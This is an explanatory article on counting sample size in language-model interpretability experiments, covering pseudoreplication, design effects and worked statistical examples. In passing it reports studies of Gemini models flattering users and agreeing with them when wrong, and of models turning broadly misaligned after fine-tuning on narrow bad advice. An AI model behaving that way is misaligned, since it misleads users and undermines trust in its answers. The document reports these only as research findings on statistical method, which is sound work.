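# The unit of analysis in interpretability studies of language models

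## What counts as one observation in a language model experiment?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Interpretability research studies the numbers it computes as it does so, usually to find out which of them represent particular content and whether they change when the text changes. Researchers use significance tests to distinguish real changes from accidents of the chosen texts, and these tests need a sample size, n. The unit of analysis is what counts as one observation in n. It is usually a patient in a drug trial, but in a language model experiment it could be anything from a single word fragment to a whole model, and n can differ by factors of thousands depending on the choice.

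### From forty texts to millions of numbers

Suppose a researcher writes 40 short-story openings and puts one of two lines in front of each. One line describes the narrator as calm, and the other describes the narrator as afraid. These two lines are the conditions. Each opening is a prompt, a text that the model receives and continues. The model is Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024. Researchers still use it. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) takes its activations from layer 12 of this model, which is the thirteenth layer because numbering starts at zero.

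The software first splits each text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. If an opening and its line total 50 tokens, 40 openings under two conditions make 4,000 tokens. For each token, the model computes a vector of 2,304 numbers and revises it in 26 successive layers (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024). Any number or vector that the model computes while processing a token is an activation. For these 4,000 tokens, one layer produces about 9.2 million numbers, and all 26 produce about 240 million. The vector for a token depends on that token and every token before it, so the fiftieth vector depends on all 50 tokens.

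A single number from such a vector rarely means anything clear. Individual neurons become active in unrelated contexts, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis for why: the model stores more features than the layer has dimensions, as directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to pull them apart. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe its two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from that list, x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt vector and also the number of entries that are not zero, so the network learns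 to describe each activation with a few entries out of a long list, its dictionary. Each entry has its own direction in the model's activation space, and that direction is what most papers call a feature. (Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent", and keep "feature" for the concept that the model may or may not represent.)

A feature has a value at every token. Google DeepMind (2024) illustrates this with a feature that seems to mark idioms, which is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The smallest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries hold 16,384 features for a layer, so 4,000 tokens give 65.5 million feature values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the standard dictionaries average close to 100 active features per token, which means only around 400,000 of those values are above zero.

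However, researchers choose the number of features when they train a dictionary. For layer 12 of this model, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,384 features to about a million, so the number of values per token depends on which dictionary a researcher downloads. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor suite for Gemma 3 models, offers a similar range of sizes and several target numbers of active features. It also includes some dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, each produced by a separate, complete training run. Gemma 2 2B itself also comes from a single training run.

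So far the model has only processed text it was given. To generate text, it computes a score for each of the 256,128 tokens in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different text, called a response, each time. If the researcher collects ten responses of 100 tokens for each of the 40 openings under each condition, that adds 800 responses and 80,000 tokens, with 1.3 billion feature values at a single layer, but no new openings.

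### What a test does with n

Suppose the researcher picks one feature that seems to mark fear and averages its activation over the tokens of each opening. Subtracting the average under "calm" from the average under "afraid" gives 40 differences, one per opening. The null hypothesis is that the average difference across all story openings of this kind is zero. If the 40 differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation s of 2, the researcher has to judge whether 0.5 is far enough from zero to reject the null hypothesis.

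The standard error answers that. It measures how much the mean would vary if the researcher drew new sets of 40 openings again and again, and its formula is s/√n. Here it is 2/√40, or about 0.32, so the observed mean lies about 1.6 standard errors from zero. A t-test turns that ratio into a p-value: the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis were true. It comes to about 0.12, which few researchers would call a finding. (A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.)

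Suppose the researcher runs every opening through the model ten times. Processing an opening involves no random draw, so the model computes the same activations each time, apart from rounding. There are now 400 differences. Their mean is still 0.5 and their standard deviation is still about 2, but the standard error falls to 0.10. The mean is therefore five standard errors from zero, and the p-value drops below one in a million, even though the repeated runs have added no information about stories.

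The formula went wrong because it assumes the observations are independent. Two observations are independent if, once you know the average, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. The variances of independent observations add up, so the sum of n of them has variance n·s². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n, and the square root of that is s/√n. When observations vary together, the variance of their sum is no longer the sum of their variances. Exact copies are the extreme case, and tokens from one text fall somewhere between copies and independent observations. Treating such related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication.

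The problem is much older than language models. Statistics Done Wrong's *Pseudoreplication* describes a study that measures the blood pressure of 100 patients per group on ten days. Each group has 1,000 data points, but a patient with a genetic tendency to low blood pressure is counted ten times. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) describes a student who records the delays of a million packets from a single run of a network simulation and reports n = 1,000,000. He considers this one experimental unit observed a million times, and warns that confidence intervals based on such counts can be off by more than an order of magnitude.

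Whether observations are independent also depends on what their average is meant to estimate. Ten responses to one story opening, each generated with its own random draws, are independent observations of how the model responds to that opening, but not of how it responds to story openings in general, because all ten reflect the quirks of the same text.

### Where the condition goes, what gets measured, and what the claim is about

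Much of the confusion over n comes from using one word for several things. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* points out that "sample", "replicate", "observation" and "experimental unit" overlap in ordinary use. For example, taking two blood samples from each rat gives twice as many samples as rats, but the sample size is still the number of rats. Language model papers often also use "sample" to mean one generated text.

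Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, distinguish three units for biologists. The experimental unit is the entity that the researcher randomly and independently assigns to a condition, and n is the number of these units. The observational unit is the entity that the researcher measures. The biological unit is the entity that the hypothesis is about; for a language model, it is easier to call this the population of the claim.

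The unit a researcher measures is often not the unit they assign to a treatment. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, gives the example of two cages of four mice, where every mouse in one cage receives drug A and every mouse in the other receives drug B. The researcher measures eight mice but assigns drugs to two cages, so n is 2. Lazic and colleagues explain that assignment matters because a test compares its result with a null distribution, which consists of the results that other random assignments could have given. Eight mice can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, but two drugs can be assigned to two cages in only two ways, which is too few for any result to be surprising.

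In the story experiment, the researcher attaches the "calm" or "afraid" line to a whole opening but measures activations at single tokens. The population depends on what the researcher concludes. The experiment has 40 openings to test whether this model represents the narrator's mood across many texts, but only one model to test whether language models in general do. Lazic and colleagues discuss a close parallel, the hypothesis that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice. Testing one strain of each kind cannot settle this, however many animals the researcher uses, because two strains may differ in intelligence for reasons unrelated to breeding.

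The biologists' definition must be broadened somewhat to fit language models, because a researcher can randomly assign an instruction to a prompt but can't randomly assign which model an existing network is. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that the researcher independently samples or manipulates. The unit is then the model in a study that compares many models, the prompt condition in a study that varies prompts within one model, and the session in a study that repeats the same questions to see how stable the answers are. Averaging can also make the unit of analysis different from the unit of measurement. In Lin's example, a researcher who averages 20 runs per model into one mean has made the model the unit of analysis.

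Features are a separate case because they are neither assigned to conditions nor repetitions of anything. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* distinguishes multiple outcomes, such as the expression of many genes in one animal, from repeated measures, such as one assay performed on the same animal at several times. Measuring the 16,384 features at one token is like measuring many genes, while measuring one feature at 50 successive tokens is like repeating the assay.

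### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested design, each lower-level unit belongs to exactly one higher-level unit. For example, tokens nest within responses because each token belongs to a single response, and responses nest within prompts because each response is generated from a single prompt.

Because observations can be nested within texts, a few texts can yield a very large number of them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which left about 247,000 activations. The study aimed to predict the errors of sparse autoencoders from these activations. The count is a fair description of the data, but it would not be a suitable n for a significance test about texts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why training a model on narrow bad advice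 can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Its main comparisons draw 50 responses to each of eight standard questions, or 400 in total, plus four per question on a wider set. Nadaf had to choose between the prompt and the response as the unit of inference, and chose the prompt because responses to the same prompt correlate. The paper reports results at both levels where they differ.

Repeated responses to one prompt are still informative. With only one response per prompt, a researcher cannot tell an effect of the wording from random variation between responses. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a design that collects many responses per prompt for this reason, and divides the variation in output into what is due to the prompt, what is due to the model, and what remains when both stay the same.

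In a crossed design, every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of another. The story experiment crosses openings with conditions, because each opening appears after both the "calm" line and the "afraid" line. If a gloomy opening raises the fear feature's activation, it does so in both conditions, and the subtraction removes most of its effect. If the researcher had used 40 openings for "calm" and 40 others for "afraid", one set could have been gloomier, and the resulting difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the line.

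Researchers also cross prompts with models. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports 1,420 prompts per model and 19,880 combinations of prompt and model, which works out to 14 models that all received the same prompts. The 19,880 combinations therefore contain only 1,420 different prompts and 14 different models, and these two counts are not interchangeable. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) also varied parts of the prompt. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 models and crossed five personas with reworded versions of the persona text, the instruction and the question, and with different answer symbols, to separate the effect of the persona from that of the wording around it.

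Most real datasets are both nested and crossed. In the story experiment, openings are crossed with conditions, ten responses are nested within each opening-condition pair, and features are crossed with tokens.

### People in a scanner

Some studies compare a model's activations with brain recordings from human participants, often made while they hear or read the same text that the model received. These studies usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres wide, and records a value for every voxel each second or two. Each round of measurements is called a time point.

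The number of values grows as quickly in brain imaging as it does in a model. If 20 participants listen to the same ten-minute story while the scanner records 60,000 voxels every two seconds, there are 300 time points and 18 million values per participant. To reduce the amount of data and the noise, researchers use an atlas, a map that divides the brain into named regions called parcels, and average the voxels in each parcel into one signal. With 400 parcels, there are 120,000 values per participant and 2.4 million in all.

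These values are related in several ways. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so neighbouring time points resemble each other. If a participant moves their head, many parcels shift at once. Voxels nest within parcels, while parcels cross with participants because the atlas marks the same regions in everybody. Time points also cross with participants, since all 20 heard the same story. The experiment has 20 people, each with a brain that developed separately, whereas 20 responses from Gemma 2 2B all come from a single set of trained weights.

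The levels of the two imagined experiments, with their counts, are as follows.

| Unit | What one of them is | Count | Relation to other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | One complete training of the language model | 1 | Contains all the model's data |
| Prompt | One story opening | 40 | Crossed with the two conditions |
| Response | One text that the model generates | 800 | Nested within a prompt and condition |
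| Token | One word or word fragment | 4,000 read, 80,000 written | Nested within a prompt or a response |
| Feature | One learned direction at one layer | 16,384 | Crossed with tokens |
| Participant | One person in the scanner | 20 | Crossed with parcels and time points |
| Parcel | One region of the brain atlas | 400 | Crossed with participants |
| Voxel | One small block of one brain | 60,000 per participant | Nested within a parcel and a participant |
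| Time point | One sweep of the scanner | 300 per participant | Crossed with participants and parcels |

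## Why do many activations from few prompts give p-values that are too small?

The word pseudoreplication comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, explains it with a hypothetical test of whether maple leaves decompose at different rates one metre and ten metres below the surface of a lake. A researcher fills 16 net bags with leaves, puts eight together at one spot at each depth, and measures how much has decomposed after a month. A t-test on the 16 bags may well find a difference, but this is only evidence that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units, so a comparison of depths needs bags at several locations along each depth.

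He accepts the test as long as the researcher claims only that the two spots differ. The error is to use the variation among bags at one spot to judge a claim about a whole depth.

### From field experiments to neurons

Hurlbert reviewed 156 papers that reported 176 field experiments. Researchers had used significance tests in 101 of the experiments, and 48 of those 101 involved pseudoreplication. Among all the experiments, including those without tests, pseudoreplication was most common where fieldwork was hardest. It occurred in 12 of the 24 experiments on small mammals, compared with 5 of the 48 on freshwater plankton, where fieldwork was easiest. Language model research has a similar imbalance of effort, since a computer can generate another thousand responses overnight but somebody has to write or find each new prompt.

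Hurlbert's later commentary, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993), lists three common forms of the error: simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication. The most relevant here is the sacrificial form, in which a researcher has several independent units in each condition but pools their measurements, losing the information about how much the units differ. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Hurlbert's term to explain why it analyses scenarios rather than single answers.

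Neuroscientists face the same temptation because one animal can supply hundreds of cells. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010) examines one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, in which 17 papers used significance tests. Only three gave enough detail for a reader to check the sample size. Two of those three appeared to have pseudoreplication, including one that reported n = 651 for a comparison of retinal cells from six mice. Another five papers looked suspicious. The issue was hand-picked, so we can't use it to estimate how common the error was in the field. Lazic and colleagues later randomly selected studies that treated pregnant animals and measured the offspring. They found genuine replication in 22% and pseudoreplication in 46%, and could not classify the other 32%.

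In the largest of these surveys, Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues (2025) scored 345 mouse studies of fragile X syndrome, a genetic cause of intellectual disability, and 300 of neurological disorders in general. Two people scored each paper independently. In both groups, most papers had at least one figure with suspected pseudoreplication. The share was higher in 2013–2024 than in 2001–2012, by 14 percentage points for fragile X (95% confidence interval 1 to 28) and 17 points for the other disorders (4 to 30).

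That increase probably doesn't reflect a decline in standards. Over the same period, the share of papers with adequate statistical details rose by more than 50 percentage points, and Eleftheriou and colleagues think the error became easier to spot. They also gave unclear papers the benefit of the doubt, which would hide more errors in the earlier period. They included only studies that could have taken several measurements from one animal, so "the majority" doesn't refer to all mouse research.

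The project started when the laboratory of Peter Kind, one of the survey's senior authors, couldn't reproduce a widely reported abnormality in the spines (tiny protrusions on nerve cells) of fragile X mice. As Kind recalls in The Transmitter's *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*, the group looked at the papers on spines and found that many had counted each spine as an independent observation.

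### The design effect

How much damage the error does depends on how similar the measurements from one source are, and on how many of them there are. Suppose a researcher has m prompts, generates k responses to each, and records one number per response. A simple model of response j to prompt i is

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

where μ is the average over all prompts of this kind, a_i is how far prompt i lies above or below that average, and e_ij is what is peculiar to the single response. If the a's have variance σ_a² and the e's have variance σ_e², a response has total variance σ² = σ_a² + σ_e². The intraclass correlation is the share of this that lies between prompts:

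ρ = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²)

The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if all responses to a prompt are identical. It is also the ordinary correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Two such responses share only a_i, so their covariance is σ_a², which equals ρσ².

To get the variance of a sum, we add up the variances of its terms and then the covariance of every ordered pair of terms. The k responses to one prompt have k variances and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of their sum is

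kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Different prompts are independent, so the sum over all m prompts has m times this variance. Dividing the sum by mk to get the mean divides the variance by (mk)², which leaves

Var(mean) = (σ²/mk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual formula for mk independent observations, and the bracket is the design effect. Didenko and colleagues take the formula from Kish's work on survey sampling, where the same problem arises when a pollster interviews several people in each household. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would estimate the mean equally well.

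For 10 prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 50 | 500 | 10.8 | 46 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100.8 | 50 |

The effective sample size can't exceed m/ρ, which is 50 here, no matter how many responses the researcher generates. But a standard error computed from the total number of responses keeps shrinking as more are added.

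A standard error that is too small produces false positives. Eleftheriou and colleagues calculate the rate for a typical mouse experiment with two groups of three animals, six cells per animal and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. If there is no difference between the groups, a t-test that treats each cell as an independent observation would still declare one 33% of the time at a 5% threshold. They find that a stricter threshold helps only modestly. Adding animals while still treating cells as independent doesn't solve the problem, because the design effect does not depend on the number of clusters m. With more animals, the true standard error and the mistaken one shrink by about the same factor.

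Having few clusters does cause an extra problem, though, because the test then also underestimates σ². *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives a false positive rate of 37% for two groups of ten observations with a correlation of 0.30 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. If all ten observations in a group share one source, the spread within the group reflects only the 70% of the variance that isn't shared. The true variance of the difference between the group means is then 3.7/0.7 ≈ 5.3 times what the test assumes.

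The same paper simulates an extreme case in which two rats are drawn from a population with a mean of 50 and measured ten times each. Treating the measurements as 20 independent observations gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value of 0.00000027 for a test against the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements and using the two averages gives an interval from −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.29. The second interval is too wide to be useful, but it reflects how little can be learned about a population from two rats.

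### Ten prompts and a thousand responses

The same thing can happen in a steering experiment. To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector to its activations at one layer while it writes, usually to push the text towards some content. Suppose a researcher takes 10 story openings and generates 50 responses to each without steering and 50 with a vector meant to make the narrator afraid. The researcher then measures the activation of one feature at a later layer, averaged over the tokens of each response. This average is 0.20 higher in the 500 steered responses than in the 500 unsteered ones.

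The example is invented, so its variances can be exact:

| Source of variation | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.136 | Some openings activate the feature more than others, with or without steering |
| Prompt-by-condition, in each condition | 0.064 | Steering moves some openings more than others |
| Responses | 0.800 | Random draws make each response to the same opening different |

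They add up to 1, the variance of a single response.

A researcher who counts responses treats the 500 in each condition as independent observations. The variance of the difference between the two means is then 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004, and the standard error is its square root, 0.063. The difference is 0.20/0.063 = 3.16 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

A researcher who counts prompts first averages the 50 responses to each opening in each condition, then subtracts the unsteered average from the steered one, which leaves 10 differences. An opening's general level affects both averages equally, so its variance of 0.136 cancels. The prompt-by-condition variation contributes 2 × 0.064 = 0.128 to the variance of each difference, and the response variation that remains after averaging contributes 2 × 0.8/50 = 0.032. Each difference therefore has a variance of 0.160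 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of their mean is 0.4/√10 = 0.126, and t is 1.58. With 9 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.15.

The standard error has doubled, so the design effect for this comparison is 4. It would be 10.8 for the mean of one condition, as in the earlier table, but using the same openings in both conditions cancels much of the shared variation. Most of the change in the p-value comes from the standard error. If the researcher corrected only the standard error and kept the 998 degrees of freedom from the response count, the p-value would be about 0.11. Using 9 degrees of freedom raises it to 0.15, because a standard deviation estimated from only 10 differences is uncertain.

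The estimate is 0.20 in both analyses because every opening supplies the same number of responses, so the average of the 500 responses equals the average of the 10 prompt averages. Correlation between observations makes their mean vary more from one repetition of the experiment to the next, without shifting it up or down. The standard error is supposed to measure that variation. If the researcher repeated the experiment with 10 new openings, the difference would typically be about 0.126 from its long-run average, not 0.063.

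This is because steering affects some openings much more than others. The prompt-by-condition variance implies that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.36 across openings. If the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20, steering lowers the feature's activation in more than a quarter of openings. A different set of 10 openings could easily include more of these. If the true average effect were zero, a test that treats responses as independent would still give p < 0.05 about a third of the time.

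If the researcher only wants to know whether steering had an effect on these 10 openings, the only randomness left is in the responses. The standard error is then √(2 × 0.8/500), or 0.057, and the evidence for an effect is strong. The leaf-bag test is valid in the same way if the claim is only about the two spots in the lake. The steering analysis becomes pseudoreplication only when the researcher generalises to story openings that the model never received.

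More responses per opening would barely help support the general claim, which requires more openings. With 500 responses per opening and condition instead of 50, and the same difference of 0.20, a test that used responses as the unit of analysis would give t = 10, but one that used prompts would give t = 1.75 and a p-value of about 0.11. If the researcher instead spread the original 500 responses per condition over 100 openings, with 5 responses each, the standard error across prompts would fall to 0.067. The same difference would then give t = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.004. The researcher would have to write 90 more openings but generate no extra responses.

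### Tokens make it worse

Suppose each response is 100 tokens long, so the experiment has 100,000 tokens. Activations at single tokens vary more than averages over whole responses, so let their total variance be 5. A test that treats each token as an independent observation has 50,000 observations in each condition and a standard error of √(2 × 5/50,000) = 0.014. The difference of 0.20 is then 14 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰. The standard error across prompts is still 0.126, nine times as large.

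The design effect can be large even when the intraclass correlation, ρ, is low. Within one condition, tokens from the same opening share a variance of 0.136 + 0.064 = 0.2 out of a total of 5, so ρ is only 0.04. But each opening supplies k = 5,000 tokens, so (k − 1)ρ is about 200. The actual design effect for that condition's mean is even higher, because tokens from the same response also share features specific to that response.

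Overlapping subsets of activations can also make p-values too small. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses a method that describes the shape of a cloud of points to compare how models represent text under different training objectives. Treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushes the p-values far below 0.05, so the paper calls this pseudoreplication and relies on effect sizes from a coarser analysis. Researchers can draw as many overlapping subsamples as they like from one set of activations, so they can make a p-value based on the number of subsamples almost arbitrarily small.

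Prompts can also be near-copies of each other. Nadaf treats a prompt and its paraphrases as a single cluster, which reduces 195 listed prompts to 75 in one test set. Nadaf also warns that counting rows in one analysis would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

### A measured case: sycophancy in Gemini models

The variances in the steering example are made up, but *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured the intraclass correlation in a real dataset of model behaviour rather than activations. Keough tested eight variants of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Each variant received the same 350 prompts under three conditions: no safety instruction, a short one and an elaborate one. Another model run scored every response from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Some runs were repeated, so the dataset has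 8,830 responses rather than the planned 8,400.

The main statistical tests treated all 8,830 responses as independent, but Keough's limitations section reports an intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171. Most people would call that weak, but with about 25 responses per prompt it gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716, roughly a fifth of the total. Keough concludes that the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow (the square root of 5.15).

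The repeated runs are a small exception because they do change the estimate. In this dataset, 87 combinations of prompt, model and condition appear five times each, so each has five times the normal weight in every average. When Keough recomputed the averages with one response per combination, the mean without safety instructions changed only from 2.21 to 2.22. The change could be much larger in a less balanced dataset.

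Keough found that Gemini 2.5 models were more sycophantic than the generations before and after them, with an average score of 1.83 compared with 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Keough analyzed the individual responses with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the responses together and compares the average ranks of the three generations (H = 293.57, p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴). For the prompt-level analysis, Keough used a Friedman test, which ranks the three generations within each of the 350 prompts (χ² = 243.49, p ≈ 10⁻⁵³). Keough reports that the direction of every main effect was the same in the clustered analysis.

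The two statistics have different formulas, so the drop from 294 to 243 doesn't directly measure the inflation. But dividing 293.57 by the design effect of 5.15 would give only 57. The Friedman result is probably larger than that because every generation answered the same prompts, as in the steering example, so differences between prompts largely cancel. The design effect is right for an average over all responses, but it can overstate the inflation for a comparison within prompts.

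A language model wrote most of Keough's prompts, working from ten examples in each of seven categories. Prompts that imitate the same example may resemble each other as Nadaf's paraphrases do, and in that case even 350 is too high a count.

The generation effect is large enough to withstand all of this, but the weakest of Keough's eight core results may not be. That result is a 0.06-point difference between the larger and smaller Gemini 3.0 models, with a corrected p-value of 0.0004 when responses are the unit of analysis. If its standard error were also 2.3 times too small, the p-value would be about 0.12, although the shared prompts may make the true factor smaller. Eleftheriou and colleagues similarly expect that conclusions based on large effects in the mouse literature will probably survive a correct analysis, but they think small effects from pseudoreplicated data need to be re-examined.

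## Should the sample be counted in responses, prompts or trained models?

The right unit depends on the study's conclusion. Many responses to one prompt are enough to describe how one model responds to that prompt. Describing how the model responds to a kind of prompt requires many prompts of that kind, and describing what a training method produces requires several models trained by that method.

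A longer version of the variance formula shows why. Suppose a researcher has S models from separate training runs, gives each of them the same m prompts and collects k responses to each prompt. The training runs differ in their averages, with variance σ_T², and the prompts differ in theirs, with variance σ_P². A prompt can also affect one model more than another (σ_TP²), and random draws make each response different (σ_R²). The mean of all the responses then has variance

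Var(mean) = σ_T²/S + σ_P²/m + σ_TP²/(Sm) + σ_R²/(Smk)

A researcher can shrink each term only by adding more of the units in its denominator, but some conclusions don't need every term. Statisticians call a factor random if the units in the experiment stand for a larger population, and fixed if the conclusion covers only those units. If the prompts are fixed, anyone who repeats the experiment uses the same prompts, so differences between prompts can't make the result vary.

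Suppose the four variances are 0.02, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.68, and the researcher has one training run and ten responses per prompt. The standard error of the mean is then as follows.

| What the conclusion covers | What changes in a repetition | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| These prompts in this model | Responses | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Prompts of this kind in this model | Prompts and responses | 0.043 | 0.014 |
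| Prompts of this kind in models trained this way | Training runs, prompts and responses | 0.148 | 0.142 |

Training runs account for only 2% of the variance here, but they dominate the bottom row because it includes only one run. Using ten times as many prompts hardly helps. The researcher also can't detect the problem from the data, because one training run isn't enough to estimate σ_T².

### Are the prompts a sample?

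Psychologists faced this question long before language models existed. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised researchers who tested many participants on a list of words and drew conclusions about words in general, after checking whether their results would hold for new participants but not for new words. Suppose people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. New participants would probably show the same difference, but if it arises because a few of those nouns are unusually common, a new list might not show it.

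Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) made the same argument about social psychology, where the stimuli are often photographs of faces or written scenarios. They recommended treating participants and stimuli as crossed random factors. Noël (2026) applies the argument to language models in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reasoning that a researcher who builds a measurement around one prompt has sampled one stimulus.

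This issue matters more for activations than for human reading times, because a model computes the same activations each time it processes a text. If the prompts are fixed, no random variation remains. The average difference across the 40 openings in the story experiment is then a fixed number, and its standard error is meaningful only if the openings represent a larger set of possible openings.

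The reply to Clark is that some sets of stimuli are complete. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a researcher who tests a model on all 8,100 additions has no others to generalise to. A company whose product sends a model the same 12 instructions every day may only want to know about those 12. For cases in between, survey statisticians multiply the variance from sampling prompts by 1 − m/M, where m is the number of prompts tested and M is the number in the population. This correction removes the variance entirely when m = M, but reduces it by only 2.5% when 200 of the 8,100 additions are tested.

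In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) repeated one analysis with thousands of combinations of published settings. Mahale calculated no p-values across the combinations because they were a designed grid and not a random sample. The confidence intervals describe only that grid.

Interpretability researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the prompts they tested, so they can't treat those prompts as the whole population. For example, researchers who find a fear feature using 40 story openings want to conclude that it marks fear in other text too. Standard question sets are a harder case, because researchers reuse the same questions and a comparison of two models on them is interesting in itself. But results on those questions may not generalize to others. Nadaf points out that the original study of emergent misalignment (Betley and colleagues, 2025) found misaligned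 answers in 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of responses to a pre-registered set of 48.

Even a good sample of prompts only supports a conclusion about their average. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The average effect over all prompts supported this, but the feature was involved only when the two names came in one order. The same note reports that steering vectors with a smooth average effect pushed a substantial fraction of individual examples the wrong way. Researchers can check for this only if they keep the result for each prompt.

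### Nadaf's persona subspace

Training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave more widely, possibly because the training changes the model's existing representation of what kind of person is writing. To look for this representation, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after a description of the writer as reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. Only the description changed, so the difference in the model's activations on the response should reflect it. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code). The main directions of these differences form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

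Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing that subspace from its activations at three layers. None of the responses were misaligned, compared with 27.7% when nothing was removed and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed.

These rates come from 2,100 responses across three training runs that share 83 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 27.7% rate, based on the 83 prompts, is 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the responses as independent would give about 25.8% to 29.6%, which is less than a third as wide. The choice doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the model trained without the removal gave misaligned responses to 58 of the 83 prompts and the model trained with it gave them to none.

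Nadaf's other sets of responses shrink even more or start out smaller.

| What Nadaf measured | Responses | Distinct prompts | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after training on insecure or educational code | 5,200 | 8 | 650 |
| Effects of removing or adding the persona subspace | 2,100 | 83 | 25 |
| Effect of spreading bad advice over several fields | 670 per trained model | 52 | 13 |

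The largest set of responses comes from only eight prompts, the fewest of any set. It includes responses from models trained on insecure code and from models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. Earlier work had found more misalignment after training on the insecure version, but Nadaf's models showed the reverse, if anything, with 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned responses for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for educational code. Collecting more responses to the same eight prompts can't show whether that reversal would hold for other questions. For this comparison, Nadaf relies mainly on the probabilities that the model assigns to prewritten aligned and misaligned answers, which were available for 75 prompts.

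For the set of 670 responses, Nadaf had kept only the overall rates and not the individual judgments, so Nadaf could not estimate how much responses to the same prompt resembled each other. Nadaf therefore calculated the confidence intervals as if there were only 52 observations, one per prompt. For a model with 26.9% misaligned responses, this gives an interval of roughly 17% to 40%, compared with 24% to 30% if n were 670. The wider interval is cautious because it assumes that extra responses to a prompt add no information, which is an intraclass correlation of 1.

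The choice of unit can also move a result across a significance threshold. Nadaf tried preventing training from changing certain directions in the model's weights. This reduced a measure of misalignment by 0.541 when Nadaf averaged over all the rows in the test set (one-sided p = 0.033, sign-flip test). When Nadaf grouped the paraphrases of each prompt, the reduction grew to 0.647, but p rose to 0.052. Both p-values are weak evidence, so the difference between them matters little. The estimate changed because prompts with many paraphrases had more weight in the row average, as the repeated runs did in Keough's data.

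### When the conclusion is that nothing happened

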